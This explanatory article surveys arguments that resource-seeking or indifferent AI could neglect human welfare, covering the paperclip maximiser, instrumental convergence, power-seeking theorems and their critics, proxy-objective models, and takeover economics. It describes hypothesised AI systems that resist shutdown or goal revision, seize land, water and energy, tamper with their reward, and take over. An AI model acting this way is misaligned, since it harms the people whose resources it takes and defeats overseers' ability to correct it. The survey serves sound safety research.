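# How AI Systems That Pursue Resources or Growth Could Neglect Human Welfare

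## What it means for an AI to neglect people

Neglect of human welfare by AI is a hypothesised harm in which AI systems, or an economy that runs on them, use energy, land and materials for purposes that don't serve people. This can happen without malice. A company that pumps an aquifer dry to cool its machines may have nothing against the farmers who relied on it, but they still lose their water. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener both voiced fears of machines escaping human control in the early decades of computing. The fear about resources is more specific, and writers on the subject describe it using a few terms in a technical sense.

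An AI system's objective is whatever its choices tend to maximise, whether or not its makers intended it. Makers can give a system the wrong objective without noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had wanted the agent to get the coin, but its behaviour suggests that its objective was closer to reaching that spot, and nothing in the training had separated the two.

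A system is misaligned when its objective conflicts with what people want or need. According to Bengio and colleagues, those people may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. An AI that makes its owner rich by ruining a town is therefore aligned with its owner but misaligned with the town's residents.

An AI system is indifferent to people if it gives their welfare no weight in its choices, whatever its moods. This is different from wanting to harm people, but an indifferent system would not necessarily leave them alone. Barnett and Gillen (2024) argue in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* that a powerful misaligned AI would treat people as obstacles to the extent that they are obstacles, and people who can switch it off are a considerable obstacle. Some of the harm in these scenarios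 is therefore deliberate, done as a means to another end.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Official definitions differ mainly in how lasting the loss has to be. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any risk from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whether or not the loss is permanent. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of loss of control, both of which appear in stories about neglect. In the active kind, AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them. In the passive kind, people hand over so many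 decisions and functions that their control weakens.

### The paperclip maximiser

The best-known illustration of indifference comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom warns against picturing a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, as a very clever person. It could serve humanity with no desire to rebel, or it could just as well have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change that goal. In his later description of how this could happen, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine starts turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

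The story takes up only a few sentences of a short paper, and Bostrom called the paper's treatment of its subject a "cartoonish sketch". No one in the story is wicked, including the programmers. It illustrates well that being very good at reaching goals does not give a system humane ones, and that a system can destroy people as a side effect of using what they need.

The paperclip story is an illustration, not a forecast. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example works because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The story is also a poor guide to what a trained AI's objective would look like. Barnett and Gillen, who are very worried about AI themselves, expect a mix of many components, only some of them ambitious. The example also depends on two assumptions that Bostrom put forward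 as possibilities: that the first superintelligence would have no rival, and that the last step up from roughly human ability might take days rather than years. Without those assumptions, people would presumably notice what the machine was doing and intervene.

In the same paper, Bostrom writes that if the benefits of superintelligence are vast enough, even a tiny share of them would guarantee everyone a very long and very good life. If so, whether people die or live comfortably could depend on whether an AI gives them no weight or a very small weight.

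### Three cases, and who loses what

Extinction, impoverishment and loss of influence need to be distinguished because writers conflate them and each requires different evidence. Extinction means that everybody dies. Impoverishment means that people fall towards or below subsistence, the minimum food, water, energy and habitable space a person needs to stay alive. Loss of influence means that people no longer decide what happens, though they may be well fed and even rich.

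In the oldest scenario, a dominant AI, either a single system or a united group of them, pursues its own objective and no human institution or rival can check it. Barnett and Gillen, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, argue that this could result from ordinary commercial demand for AI that can do science on the scale of curing cancer. A system able to push such a project past years of unforeseen obstacles has to be good at steering towards outcomes. Training adjusts a system according to its outward behaviour, so it only loosely determines which outcomes the system pursues. Resources and power help with most outcomes, and people want the same resources and can fight back. In this scenario everyone, including the company that built the system, loses control and then perhaps their lives.

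Experts disagree about how likely human extinction is. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives it as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Barnett and Gillen are slightly less categorical, predicting either extinction or total loss of control over the future. They allow in a footnote that a misaligned AI might keep people alive because its training happened to leave it with a motive connected to human survival. The claim that AI would cause extinction therefore needs an argument beyond the one for loss of control. Other experts doubt that things would go that far. Bengio and colleagues record the views that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities and that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

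The same end could come with no single AI in charge. Suppose many companies run by AI systems and staffed by machines compete with one another, and those that keep slow human managers fall behind. Andrew Critch calls a network of such companies a "production web" when they supply one another and no longer need people. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which farmland, drinking water and oxygen are depleted until people cannot survive. Nobody in the scenario chooses this outcome, and switching off one company would not prevent it.

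Under this kind of neglect, people lose wages early and then gradually lose influence, possibly during an economic boom. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this stage relative disempowerment: people keep their purchasing power while a growing share of the economy serves something other than people. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and supply chains for human goods shrink because people have so little money to spend. Some things, such as entertainment, might stay very cheap, so a person could have excellent virtual company but be unable to afford bread. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the cruellest regimes of the past depended on human labour, and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. Automation would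 remove that limit on how far people could be neglected.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that feedback in such scenarios always pushes society towards catastrophe while hardly anyone resists. Jedlička argues that history suggests otherwise: people who see such a change coming will interpret it, organise around it and fight over it, so the process may stall, reverse or branch. This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth slide, but a weaker one to the claim that people would lose the fight. Kulveit and colleagues describe states coming to need citizens less as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and much of citizens' leverage came from that need. Much therefore depends on whether people start resisting before they lose that leverage.

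In the remaining case, AI systems do what their owners ask, and the owners no longer need anyone else. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago compares such owners with rentier states, which live off a natural resource instead of taxing their citizens and so get little back from spending on them. Owners of labour-replacing AI would have the same reason to stop paying for education, salaries and welfare, and people would become unable to sustain themselves. The main danger is impoverishment for those who own nothing that the automated economy requires, while the owners benefit. The definition of loss of control that Bengio and colleagues use excludes this case, because somebody is still in control. Bostrom described a version of it in 2003, in which the creators of a superintelligence build it to serve only themselves.

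The evidence for this case is so far thin and mixed. Bengio and colleagues think that AI may shift earnings from workers to owners of capital. They also note that earlier waves of automation brought strong wage gains for many workers after periods of real hardship, and that economists disagree about whether this would happen again if machines outdid people at nearly every task. A commenter on the version of *The Intelligence Curse* posted at LessWrong, a discussion site, objects that AI able to do every job in the economy could also do the jobs in weapons plants, so the scenario seems to assume that progress stops when AI can replace all workers but is not yet dangerous. If the commenter is right, an economy run by obedient AI would be temporary, though it could still last long enough for people to starve.

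### Why neglect can kill

Lacking money or influence does not in itself kill people, but neglect can kill them by leaving them without what they physically need to survive. People need food, fresh water, land to supply both, and surroundings within a narrow range of temperature, all of which are also inputs to industry. None of these needs can substitute for another, so a person with plenty of food but no water dies within days.

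The energy demands of people and AI hardware can both be measured in watts, or joules per second. An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, which averages 97 watts over the day's 86,400 seconds, or roughly the power of an old-fashioned 100-watt light bulb. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can draw 700 watts, about as much as seven people get from food. Food for eight billion people amounts to some 800 billion watts, only a few per cent of the world's present energy use.

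A resting person uses only about 100 watts, but supplying that energy as food takes a lot of land because it comes through plants. A field crop typically stores about one per cent of the sunlight that falls on it, often less, while a solar panel turns around a fifth into electricity. Anyone who valued only computation would replace wheat fields with solar panels. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems get more out of land and energy than people do, there will be market pressure to move both away from human uses. Machines also compete with people for water, since chip factories wash silicon in it and power stations and data centres use it for cooling. The least obvious human need is a tolerable temperature. A resting body gives off most of its energy as heat, but it cannot do so when the air is too hot and humid, however well the person eats and drinks. Machines release their heat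 into the same air, and many of them keep working at temperatures that kill people.

### The chain of claims

For neglect to end in mass death, four things have to be true together:

1. The objective leaves people out.
2. Resources are useful to that objective.
3. People cannot stop the system that pursues it.
4. The resources people live on are worth taking.

People can lose influence even if only the third claim is true. The deadlier outcomes require the other claims too, although in the obedient economy the objective belongs to the owners, who may only have to withhold what they already have. Competing firms need not share an objective, since the combined effect of their many separate objectives leaves people out.

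Critics dispute some part of every step in the argument. The footnote about training that leaves an AI with some concern for human survival is a concession that its objectives might not exclude people entirely. On the usefulness of resources, Barnett and Gillen consider the objection that an AI might have a modest objective, solve one problem and pursue nothing further. They answer that developers cannot ensure that training produces such a modest objective, and that a request to cure cancer is already ambitious. This is a fair reason not to count on modest objectives, but it doesn't establish how common they would be.

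According to Bengio and colleagues, whether people could stop such a system depends on what it can do, whether it tends to use those abilities against human control, and how much access its deployers give it. In February 2026, they judged that AI agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough for loss of control to occur. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) had described behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice and an early warning of loss of control.

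The claim that the resources people use are worth taking gets the least attention of the four. The paperclip story assumes a machine with unlimited demand, which makes every hectare worth taking. An indifferent AI that needed less, or could get energy and materials more easily from deserts or space, might leave the wheat fields alone because clearing them was not worth the trouble. Whether it would do so depends on how much a growing machine economy would use, how soon it would run short of easier supplies, and what it would give up by leaving people's resources alone.

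## Why more resources help with most large goals

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal, as when a student saves money to travel. If a few instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal, an outsider could predict a good deal of a powerful AI's behavior without knowing its objective. Acquiring energy, land and materials is the obvious candidate, since it is hard to think of a large project that needs none of them.

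The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a robot that plays chess. Chess is harmless, but the robot can't win games if it is switched off, and it wins more games with more computing power. Without special precautions, it would therefore resist being switched off and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

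*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) splits the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis, which the paperclip maximiser illustrates, is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Bostrom's list of these includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources.

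### When an agent leaves people's land alone

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses a mathematical model to work out when an agent would decide that somebody else's resources are not worth taking, which neither thesis settles. The model's world is divided into separate regions, and people live in one of them. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions use resources up, and others produce more than they use, as a solar panel eventually does. The agent scores each plan by adding up the value it places on the final state of each region, and it follows the plan with the highest score.

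Suppose the agent can score *u* elsewhere if it takes nothing from the people's region, and *v* if it uses the resources it can take from there. Let *d* be the most that the state of the people's region can change the agent's score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if taking the resources yields at least as many as it uses, and *v* is greater than *u* + *d*, every best plan includes taking them. If the agent is indifferent to the state of the people's region, *d* is zero, so the second condition is met whenever *v* is greater than *u*.

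The paper illustrates this with a toy world made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it for good and yields one unit of energy, or it can use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. It scores a point for every 1 outside the people's region. Suppose the people's region is 0110 and the rest of the world is 0000. If the agent leaves the people alone, it has to burn two outside bits to turn the other two into 1s, and it scores 2. If it burns all four of the people's bits instead, it can turn all four outside bits into 1s and score 4.

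An agent that cared about the people's region might still destroy the pattern 0110 if it didn't share the people's preferences. For example, if it valued 1s there too, it would convert the zeros or burn them for energy, and people who needed that particular pattern would lose it.

The indifferent agent has no reason to touch the region if taking its resources would use more than it yields, or if more resources wouldn't improve the agent's score anywhere else. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundance elsewhere gives an agent no reason to spare the Earth, because it can take the asteroids and the Earth as well. They estimate that a square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, roughly the energy in a person's daily food. They find it implausible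 that collecting this energy would use more resources than it was worth, but they don't estimate how much it would use.

The agent in this model foresees the result of every plan, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that practical systems must rely on approximations. The model also assumes that the agent is indifferent, so it helps show what such an agent would do but not how likely anyone is to build one.

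### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines agents whose goals are unknown. For example, an agent might face a fork where going left means being switched off for good, and going right leads to a corridor with doors to a workshop and a library. It can enter either room and stay there forever. Its goal assigns a score to each of these three endings, and only the ending matters to it.

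There are six ways to assign the scores 1, 2 and 3 to the three endings. In two of them, the switched-off ending gets the 3, so the agent goes left. In the other four, the 3 is behind one of the doors, so the agent goes right. The agent therefore stays switched on under two-thirds of these goals, though none of them places any value on survival itself. If the corridor had 99 doors, the agent would go right under 99 in 100 of the possible goals.

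Turner and colleagues define power as how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If each ending's score under a goal is a random number between 0 and 1, a switched-off agent has only one possible ending and averages 1/2. An agent in a corridor that leads to two endings can pick the better one, so it averages 2/3.

The general theorem works the same way as the fork. Swapping which outcomes get which scores produces all the variants of a goal. If one branch offers a copy of everything in the other branch plus extra options, more variants favour the larger branch than the smaller one, provided that the extra options are sometimes the best ones and that the two branches don't lead into each other. Turner and colleagues also prove that, for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run, most variants favour avoiding any one permanent ending,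 such as shutdown.

"Most" here counts every variant of a goal equally. AI developers don't choose goals that way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one. Their theorem also doesn't cover resources. They only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Even a step that leads to more power, as they define it, isn't always best for most goals. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment where one step leads to more power than the other (3/4 against 2/3) but is the best move for only a third of goals. This can happen because power is an average across goals, and a position can have a high average by being excellent for a few goals even if other positions are slightly better for most.

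A larger gap between the theorem and the systems developers train is that the theorem is about optimal behaviour, which training rarely produces in complicated environments. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, found similar tendencies without assuming optimality. Their result covers many kinds of decision-maker, as long as changing some setting can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes. It doesn't establish which settings training would produce.

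Turner has since criticised how people use this work. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner regrets having "misdirected thousands of hours" towards power-seeking theorems. Turner argues that in most modern training, reward is a number that controls how strongly each update changes the network, and the finished system need not value it. Turner also argues that people can't predict what training will produce by counting possibilities. The same reasoning would lead them to expect neural networks to memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, but networks often do well on new examples.

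This objection is strong against reading the theorem as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about systems that developers deliberately train to act on their own, a case Turner's essay sets aside. When a commenter asked about very long training on the outcomes of an agent's actions, Turner agreed that it could be dangerous, since developers who train for agency may well get it. Another critic replied to the essay that developers had already moved in that direction by using reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models' chains of reasoning.

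### Useful to have or worth pursuing

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to an earlier step, arguing that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and usually fails. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to seize a power station, because doing so would delay the delivery.

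Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between two options, the AI is then as likely to prefer one as the other. Over a series of decisions, Gallow finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping one's present desires, and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. Gallow concludes that the biases that do exist give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

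In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a partial reply. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of gambles it can bring about, where a gamble is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If one position enlarges that set in every direction, every agent that prefers at least one outcome to another will choose it. Extra money, energy or computing power could enlarge the set this way, though Tarsney admits that this is quite an idealisation. Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly over what counts as an outcome. Gallow allows that an AI may dislike interrupting its work to gather resources, and gathering them would then rule out a future it might have preferred.

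Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no complete ranking by power can predict what an unknown agent will do. Suppose there are three possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions, neither of which is simply more powerful. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves an even chance of the other two. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes two of the outcomes equally and dislikes the third prefers the first position, which gives it a good result for certain instead of four times in five. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 3/5 chance of that outcome instead of 1/2.

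Such cases matter less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. Most goals favour seeking that power unless the agent is already doing very well or would have to give up a great deal in the attempt. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict rather little in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power and seeking it is dangerous. The argument is therefore strongest for an AI that is dominant or could soon become so.

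*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), by the philosopher David Thorstad, raises an objection that is harder to answer. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. Likewise, showing that an AI would disempower humanity requires showing both that power would be useful to it and that nothing else it values would hold it back.

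Thorstad also argues that the same counting argument can predict harmless behaviour. He replaces the switched-off ending with "Dreamland", a closed network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. With three Dreamland endings on the left and two rooms on the right, the highest score falls on the left three times in five, so the theorem's logic implies that most agents would choose Dreamland. A sophisticated agent might treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then the number of endings is not a good guide to its behaviour. If the agent would enter Dreamland, developers have an easy way to keep dangerous agents occupied.

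This greatly weakens the counting argument but does much less damage to the model with regions, which doesn't count goals. In that model, the agent takes the land because it values the land and has no reason to leave it alone. Thorstad accepts this, comparing it to grinding coffee beans without considering their welfare, but finds it unsurprising. Thorstad also expects designers to give the people's region a high weight. In the toy world, that would help only if the designers also got the agent to value the right things about the region. Thorstad also suggests making agents averse to risk or limiting how much they can value any outcome. Whether such a limit would curb an agent's pursuit of resources depends on the details.

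### How much is enough

If an AI that maximises its objective is told to "make as many paperclips as possible", it has no stopping point, because another tonne of steel always means more paperclips. If it is told to "make 1,000 paperclips", it needs about a kilogram of wire, and once it is certain that it has made them, more wire adds nothing.

An AI told to "make 1,000 paperclips and be as sure as possible" could keep using resources after it has made them. Suppose it starts with a 1 per cent chance of having miscounted, and each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The chance of error falls to 0.1 per cent, then to 0.01 per cent, and never reaches zero. Recounting can add at most one percentage point of certainty, but an AI with no other use for its time would keep doing it, and might then build better scales and post guards around the box. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence*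 (2014) that a careful reasoner never becomes completely certain that it has finished. An AI that maximises the probability of having made 1,000 paperclips would therefore behave this way even if its makers only meant to tell it to make 1,000.

A small penalty for each recount changes the result completely. If the penalty is equivalent to losing 0.01 percentage points of success, the AI does two recounts and stops, because a third would add only 0.009 points. But the penalty has to be part of the AI's objective. Diverting electricity from a town carries no penalty in the AI's calculation unless someone has included one.

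Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne extended this reasoning to agents that learn from reward, in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1, and an agent that gets its reward from a camera pointed at the display. The agent's experience fits the goal of improving the world and the goal of making the camera see a high number equally well. A capable agent could test which one earns the reward by holding a paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If that works, its reward is at the maximum, but it can still raise the chance that the reward stays there by guarding the camera against breakdowns, accidents and people who want to remove the paper. The agent can always use more energy to protect the camera a little better, but people need some of that energy to grow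 food.

Their argument shows that limiting an agent's reward need not limit its energy use. It depends on several disputable assumptions, including that the agent has no strong built-in bias towards the intended goal and that it could beat people in a contest over the camera. Turner's objection that trained systems need not value their reward applies here too. Each addition to the agent's protection is also worth less than the last, so an agent that cared even slightly about something else might stop early.

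Similar reasoning applies to goals whose value levels off gradually. Suppose an AI values *n* paperclips at *n*/(*n* + 1,000), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. A million paperclips are worth 0.9990 and two million are worth 0.9995. If the AI could double its million by seizing a steelworks, but would lose everything if people defeated it, it should try only if the chance of defeat was below about 1 in 2,000. An AI that valued every paperclip equally would accept any chance below 1 in 2. Diminishing returns therefore make an AI much more cautious while people can still fight back, but hardly restrain it once they can't.

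Time also matters, because gathering resources delays the work they are for. Suppose a machine makes 100 paperclips a day, but could stop for ten days to build a second machine like itself. With less than 20 days left, it makes more paperclips by working alone. With 100 days left, building first yields 18,000 paperclips instead of 10,000. If there is no deadline, the better choice depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 for how much next period's gains are worth relative to today's. At 0.93 a day the second machine isn't worth the wait, and at 0.94 it is. A goal that seems modest but has no end date can therefore favour long preparation. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference page, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to keep a single button pressed.

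Another way to limit demand is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. A satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. If a 95 per cent chance of having 1,000 paperclips is good enough, the AI in the example doesn't need to recount them. However, the rule also allows extravagant plans that pass the threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares observe that building another powerful, goal-driven agent would be a sure way to satisfice. The outcome would depend largely on which acceptable plan the AI found first, and a designer would want some further reason to expect one that uses few resources.

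### Whether the AI could trust its helpers

However, building powerful helpers could work against an AI's own goal. The economist Joshua Gans argued in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that a paperclip maximiser might hold itself back for this reason. In his model, the AI can take resources from others only by creating another AI that specialises in gaining power. The new AI would be stronger than its creator and would use the resources it gathered to gain more power instead of making paperclips. The paperclip maximiser would then face the same control problem that people face with it. If it foresaw this, it would do better not to build the helper and to make do with the resources it had.

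Gans's conclusion depends on how AI systems improve themselves. The restraint disappears if the AI can gather resources without a helper, or if it can build one that reliably shares its objective. Because an AI is software, copying itself seems an easy way to build such a helper. This would work for a paperclip maximiser, since an exact copy would pursue the same paperclips, but not for every kind of agent. A copy of the agent in Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's example might care about the number in front of its own camera, and would then compete with the original for energy.

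## What happens to human needs that an objective leaves out

A route planner that counts only minutes will send a driver over a £20 toll bridge to save ten seconds. Its calculation leaves out money, so any time saved, however small, outweighs any toll. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). If a system optimises something that depends on only some of the variables it can affect, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, they may hate the result. Russell writes that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and compares this to the story of King Midas, whose food turned to gold at his touch.

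An AI has a reason to push a variable that its objective leaves out to an extreme only if doing so frees something it can use to pursue that objective. An AI that maximises steel output has no reason to repaint the town hall, but it has a reason to drain the town's reservoir if its furnaces need cooling. Most of what people live on is, like the reservoir, something an AI could use to pursue its objective.

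*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, questions how far Russell's remark applies. The remark is probably true when an AI pushes the variables in its objective to values that would never occur naturally, but less obviously true when ordinary values are enough. A steelworks that only has to produce its usual tonnage can leave the reservoir alone. But keeping output steady is also a form of optimisation, as the post's title suggests, and an AI might hoard water to do it, much as the paperclip maker kept recounting its paperclips.

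### A model of the missing variable

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into theorems. Their model describes the world as a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Limited resources restrict which combinations are possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. People can change the world only through a robot, which they give a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in that covers only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world bit by bit, bringing the proxy ever closer to its highest possible value. The model assumes nothing else about the robot's behaviour.

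Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world ever settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the world would not have settled yet. This is true whichever attributes the designers include, as long as they leave at least one out.

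This need not be a disaster, because people might still be comfortable when the omitted attributes reach their floors. The main theorem gives two conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. The first is that pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for people. The second is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor. For any level of misery, there is then a floor low enough that the robot will eventually make people worse off than that.

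The condition about pushing attributes too far fails if people are happy to swap one good for another without limit. If they care only about the total amount of two goods that take the same resources to make, the robot could replace all of one with the other and nobody would mind. The condition typically holds when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the last or takes more resources to make. For example, a thousandth car would not make up for losing the last of the drinking water.

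### Getting better before getting worse

A small example shows how this might look to the people living through it. Suppose there are 100 units of resources to divide between manufactured goods, C₁, and fresh water, C₂. People's welfare is √C₁ + √C₂, so they value both, and each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The AI maximises only C₁. At the start, 10 units go to manufactured goods, 40 go to water, and 50 are idle. The AI uses the idle units first because they are the easiest to take.

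| C₁ (goods) | C₂ (water) | Idle | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 9.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 12.6 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

When the AI has used up the idle units, welfare is only about half a per cent below the maximum the budget allows, which is reached at 50 units of each good. After that, the AI can increase C₁ only by reducing C₂, and it keeps doing so until no water is left.

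Welfare ends at 10, up from 9.5 at the start. The square-root formula doesn't account for death, so a total lack of water only lowers the welfare score by some points. The main theorem doesn't help here, because the minimum for water is zero and welfare can't fall very far. The example needs a subsistence level to account for deaths. If people need at least 20 units of water to live, they start to die as soon as C₂ drops below 20, when the formula still puts their welfare 41 per cent above its starting value.

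Early improvement is therefore no evidence of safety. An AI that maximised people's welfare would also start by making goods, because goods are scarcer at first and each extra unit adds more welfare than an extra unit of water. The two AIs would act identically until goods and water both stood at 40. Welfare would rise from 9.5 to 12.6 in either case, so anyone judging the AIs by results might well put the wrong one in charge of more. After that, the better AI would raise both goods and water to 50, while the other would leave water at 40 until the idle units ran out. In a world with more idle land and energy, the early improvement would last longer.

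The early rise can happen even when no resources are idle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that chooses what to show its users. People care about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. This uses the whole budget and gives a total of 16. If the site maximises only revenue and engagement, the total can climb to 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the other two at zero.

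The obvious precaution is to monitor the omitted attributes directly. In the table, anyone tracking water would see it fall and notice the problem at once. But designers often omit an attribute because they can't measure it. In the website example, advertising revenue is easy to count, while community well-being is extremely hard to assess.

### Freezing, revising and switching off

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. The first is to make the AI keep every omitted attribute unchanged. In the table, water would stay at 40 and the AI would stop at 60 units of goods, which is nearly ideal. But the AI would have to protect many things that nobody has specified. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by penalising any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing so reliably will remain hard.

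The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This doesn't work against the worst imaginable robot, which might destroy a lake to make one extra screw. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, so it takes from omitted attributes only what it uses for the proxy. People can then make steady progress by always asking for the attributes that would currently benefit them most per unit of resources.

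With 60 units of goods and 40 of water, people would tell the AI to maximise water. If it moved 10 units from goods to water between reviews, they would find 50 of each at the next review and could stop there. If it moved 40, they would find 20 of goods and 80 of water, and would be worse off than before. Revising the objective therefore works only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. Combining revision with freezing the attributes the objective omits leads to the best possible state, but only under the assumptions behind both remedies.

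People must also remain able to revise the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the robot must not hinder them, but Bostrom lists keeping one's present goals among the things most capable agents would pursue, which would give an AI a reason to resist revision. These remedies therefore suit an AI that people still control, and offer little protection against a dominant one.

Drafting an objective more carefully is unlikely to remove the need to revise it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that a perfect specification of what people want is "routinely not possible", for much the same reasons that contracts have gaps. Foreseeing every circumstance takes too much effort, and some information becomes available only later. Businesses cope by planning to renegotiate or by relying on a third party, such as a court, to fill the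 gaps. A company can usually renegotiate a flawed contract, but people who had given a flawed objective to a dominant AI would be unable to renegotiate it.

### Five ways to fail after a takeover

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), starts from that situation. "P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner imagine an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. A takeover follows, after which the AI makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere. The loss of control could be active or passive.

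The AI then plans the whole economy. Output, *Y*, depends on the stock of machines and computers, *K*, of which a fraction *δ* wears out each year. In the good scenario, the AI chooses human consumption, *C*, to maximise people's total welfare over time. Later welfare counts for less, at a discount rate *ρ*. A rate of 3 per cent a year corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.97.

In the first failure, the AI doesn't care about people. It solves the same problem with some other good, *C*†, in place of human consumption:

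maximise ∫ e^(−*ρt*) *u*(*C*†) d*t*, subject to d*K*/d*t* = *Y* − *C*† − *δK*

Here *u* is the value that the AI places on a given amount of the good. If *C*† is paperclips, all output goes into paperclips, repairs or new machines. The problem doesn't include human food, so people get none. Growiec and Prettner simplify by assuming that everyone dies at the moment of takeover, though people with stored food would survive for a while.

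The next failure is a proxy that is too narrow, which Growiec and Prettner take from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Human consumption consists of *C*₁ and *C*₂, but the AI values only *C*₁:

maximise ∫ e^(−*ρt*) *u*(*C*₁) d*t*, subject to d*K*/d*t* = *Y* − *C*₁ − *C*₂ − *δK*

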